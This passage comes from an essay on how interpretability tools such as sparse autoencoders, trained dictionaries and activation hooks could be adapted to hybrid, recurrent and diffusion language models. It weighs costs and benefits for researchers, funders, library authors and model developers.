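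A researcher who claims that a finding also applies to other architectures could test the claim by predicting what should appear in another architecture before looking. The DeepMind team suggests prioritising topics that have remained relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

### What researchers and funders could do now

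The most direct way to estimate s is to test each new method on one hybrid and one diffusion model. Small Qwen3.5 models and LLaDA are reasonable choices because their weights are public. The test should include a comparable transformer and measure success on a task, such as detecting known lies. The DeepMind team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and would have learned faster by testing them on concrete tasks than by improving their reconstruction scores. A good reconstruction score on a hybrid could also be a poor guide to how well the method works on such tasks.

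However, testing on two additional models may triple the work for a small group, and a method that doesn't yet work on transformers is hardly worth testing elsewhere. The result also may not change anyone's decision. Suppose a researcher thinks method B's survival share is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. At p = 0.4, A is worth 0.96 and B is worth either 0.96 or 1.20, so the researcher can choose B without a test. At p = 0.6, A is worth 0.94 and B is worth either 0.69 or 1.05, so the test could change the choice and is worth about 0.055. It would therefore be better to expect these tests for methods that people are about to scale up or rely on than to require them for every paper.

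Stating a method's access requirements takes much less work. A few lines in each paper would let someone with a new architecture quickly see whether the method could work at all.

Such statements can miss important assumptions because authors often don't know which ones matter until the method fails. A researcher who had worked only with ordinary transformers might not think to mention that the residual stream is a single vector. The statements could also become a formality that nobody reads, and they are of little use if authors write them only after testing a second architecture.

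Funders could pay for pipelines that other people can rerun, as well as for trained dictionaries. A pipeline includes the code for collecting activations, training the tool and evaluating it, along with the settings and enough documentation for a stranger to use it. This would make sense even if the field never moved beyond transformers, because a new transformer makes an old dictionary almost as obsolete as a new architecture does.

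But trained dictionaries let groups without much computing power study large models, and they give everyone the same features to discuss. If ten groups rerun a pipeline instead, they may get ten different dictionaries, because SAE features vary between training runs. Pipelines also stop working when nobody maintains them, and some universities can't afford to run even a well-maintained one. A sensible compromise is to release both the dictionaries and the pipeline, and to set aside part of the grant for rerunning the pipeline on a model that comes out later.

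Software is the other practical obstacle. Interpretability libraries add hooks to a model so that researchers can read or change its activations at specific points. These libraries already support some hybrids, but a hook for attention weights won't work on a recurrent layer because the layer has no attention weights.

A more general library could name its hooks after what each component does, with hooks for the residual stream, the input and output of each token mixer and MLP, and the recurrent state where there is one. For a diffusion model, each activation would also need a pass number. If a model lacks a component, as Mamba lacks a separate MLP, the library should report an error instead of substituting another one.

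The recurrent state is the hardest part for a library to support. To save time, Mamba's standard software computes the recurrence without writing every intermediate state to the GPU's main memory, so hooks can't read them. Researchers need a slower version of the code that keeps the states, and they have to check that it gives the same results. In a Mamba-2 model with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving one layer's state at each of 1,000 tokens takes about 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so a library should let researchers save the state only at the tokens they choose.

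A common interface can also make different things look the same. The output of a Gated DeltaNet layer could mean the vector before or after its output gate, and a researcher might compare the wrong one with the output of attention without noticing. General software is also more work to maintain, and many users only need attention hooks for a few popular transformers. Writing an adapter when a new design becomes popular may take less work than preparing for designs that never become popular. General hooks are easiest to justify for the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of layers, which nearly every current design has.

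### Could developers keep their designs interpretable?

Researchers would not have to keep adapting to new architectures if developers chose designs that people can understand. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that interpretability should be a design principle for alignment rather than an auxiliary diagnostic tool. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire says it believes it can engineer understandable frontier AI systems. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in that being true.

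If they are right, p depends partly on what developers choose. They could stay with architectures that the tools already cover, or adopt a new one only after someone has adapted the tools to it. Barez and colleagues list interpretability by design as one of three broad approaches for the field, and include sparse transformers among their examples.

The main obstacles are competition and cost. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the most competitive ways of developing AI produce systems that people can't interpret. The DeepMind team sees some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable ones. A company that gives up a more efficient design spends more every time someone uses its model, while its competitors avoid that expense. Because deployed models still have conventional, dense designs, Barez and colleagues expect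 that researchers will need to keep analysing already trained models for some time.

These replies are convincing as objections to requiring models that are transparent by construction, but less convincing as objections to smaller concessions. When two recurrent layers perform equally well, a developer could choose the one that existing tools handle better. It could also release code that exposes the recurrent state, or give outside researchers early access to a new design so they can adapt their tools before release. These steps would make existing tools easier to adapt at little expense to the developer, though they wouldn't make the model itself easy to understand. Larger concessions would probably require regulation or an agreement between companies, since a developer that made them alone could lose customers to competitors that didn't.
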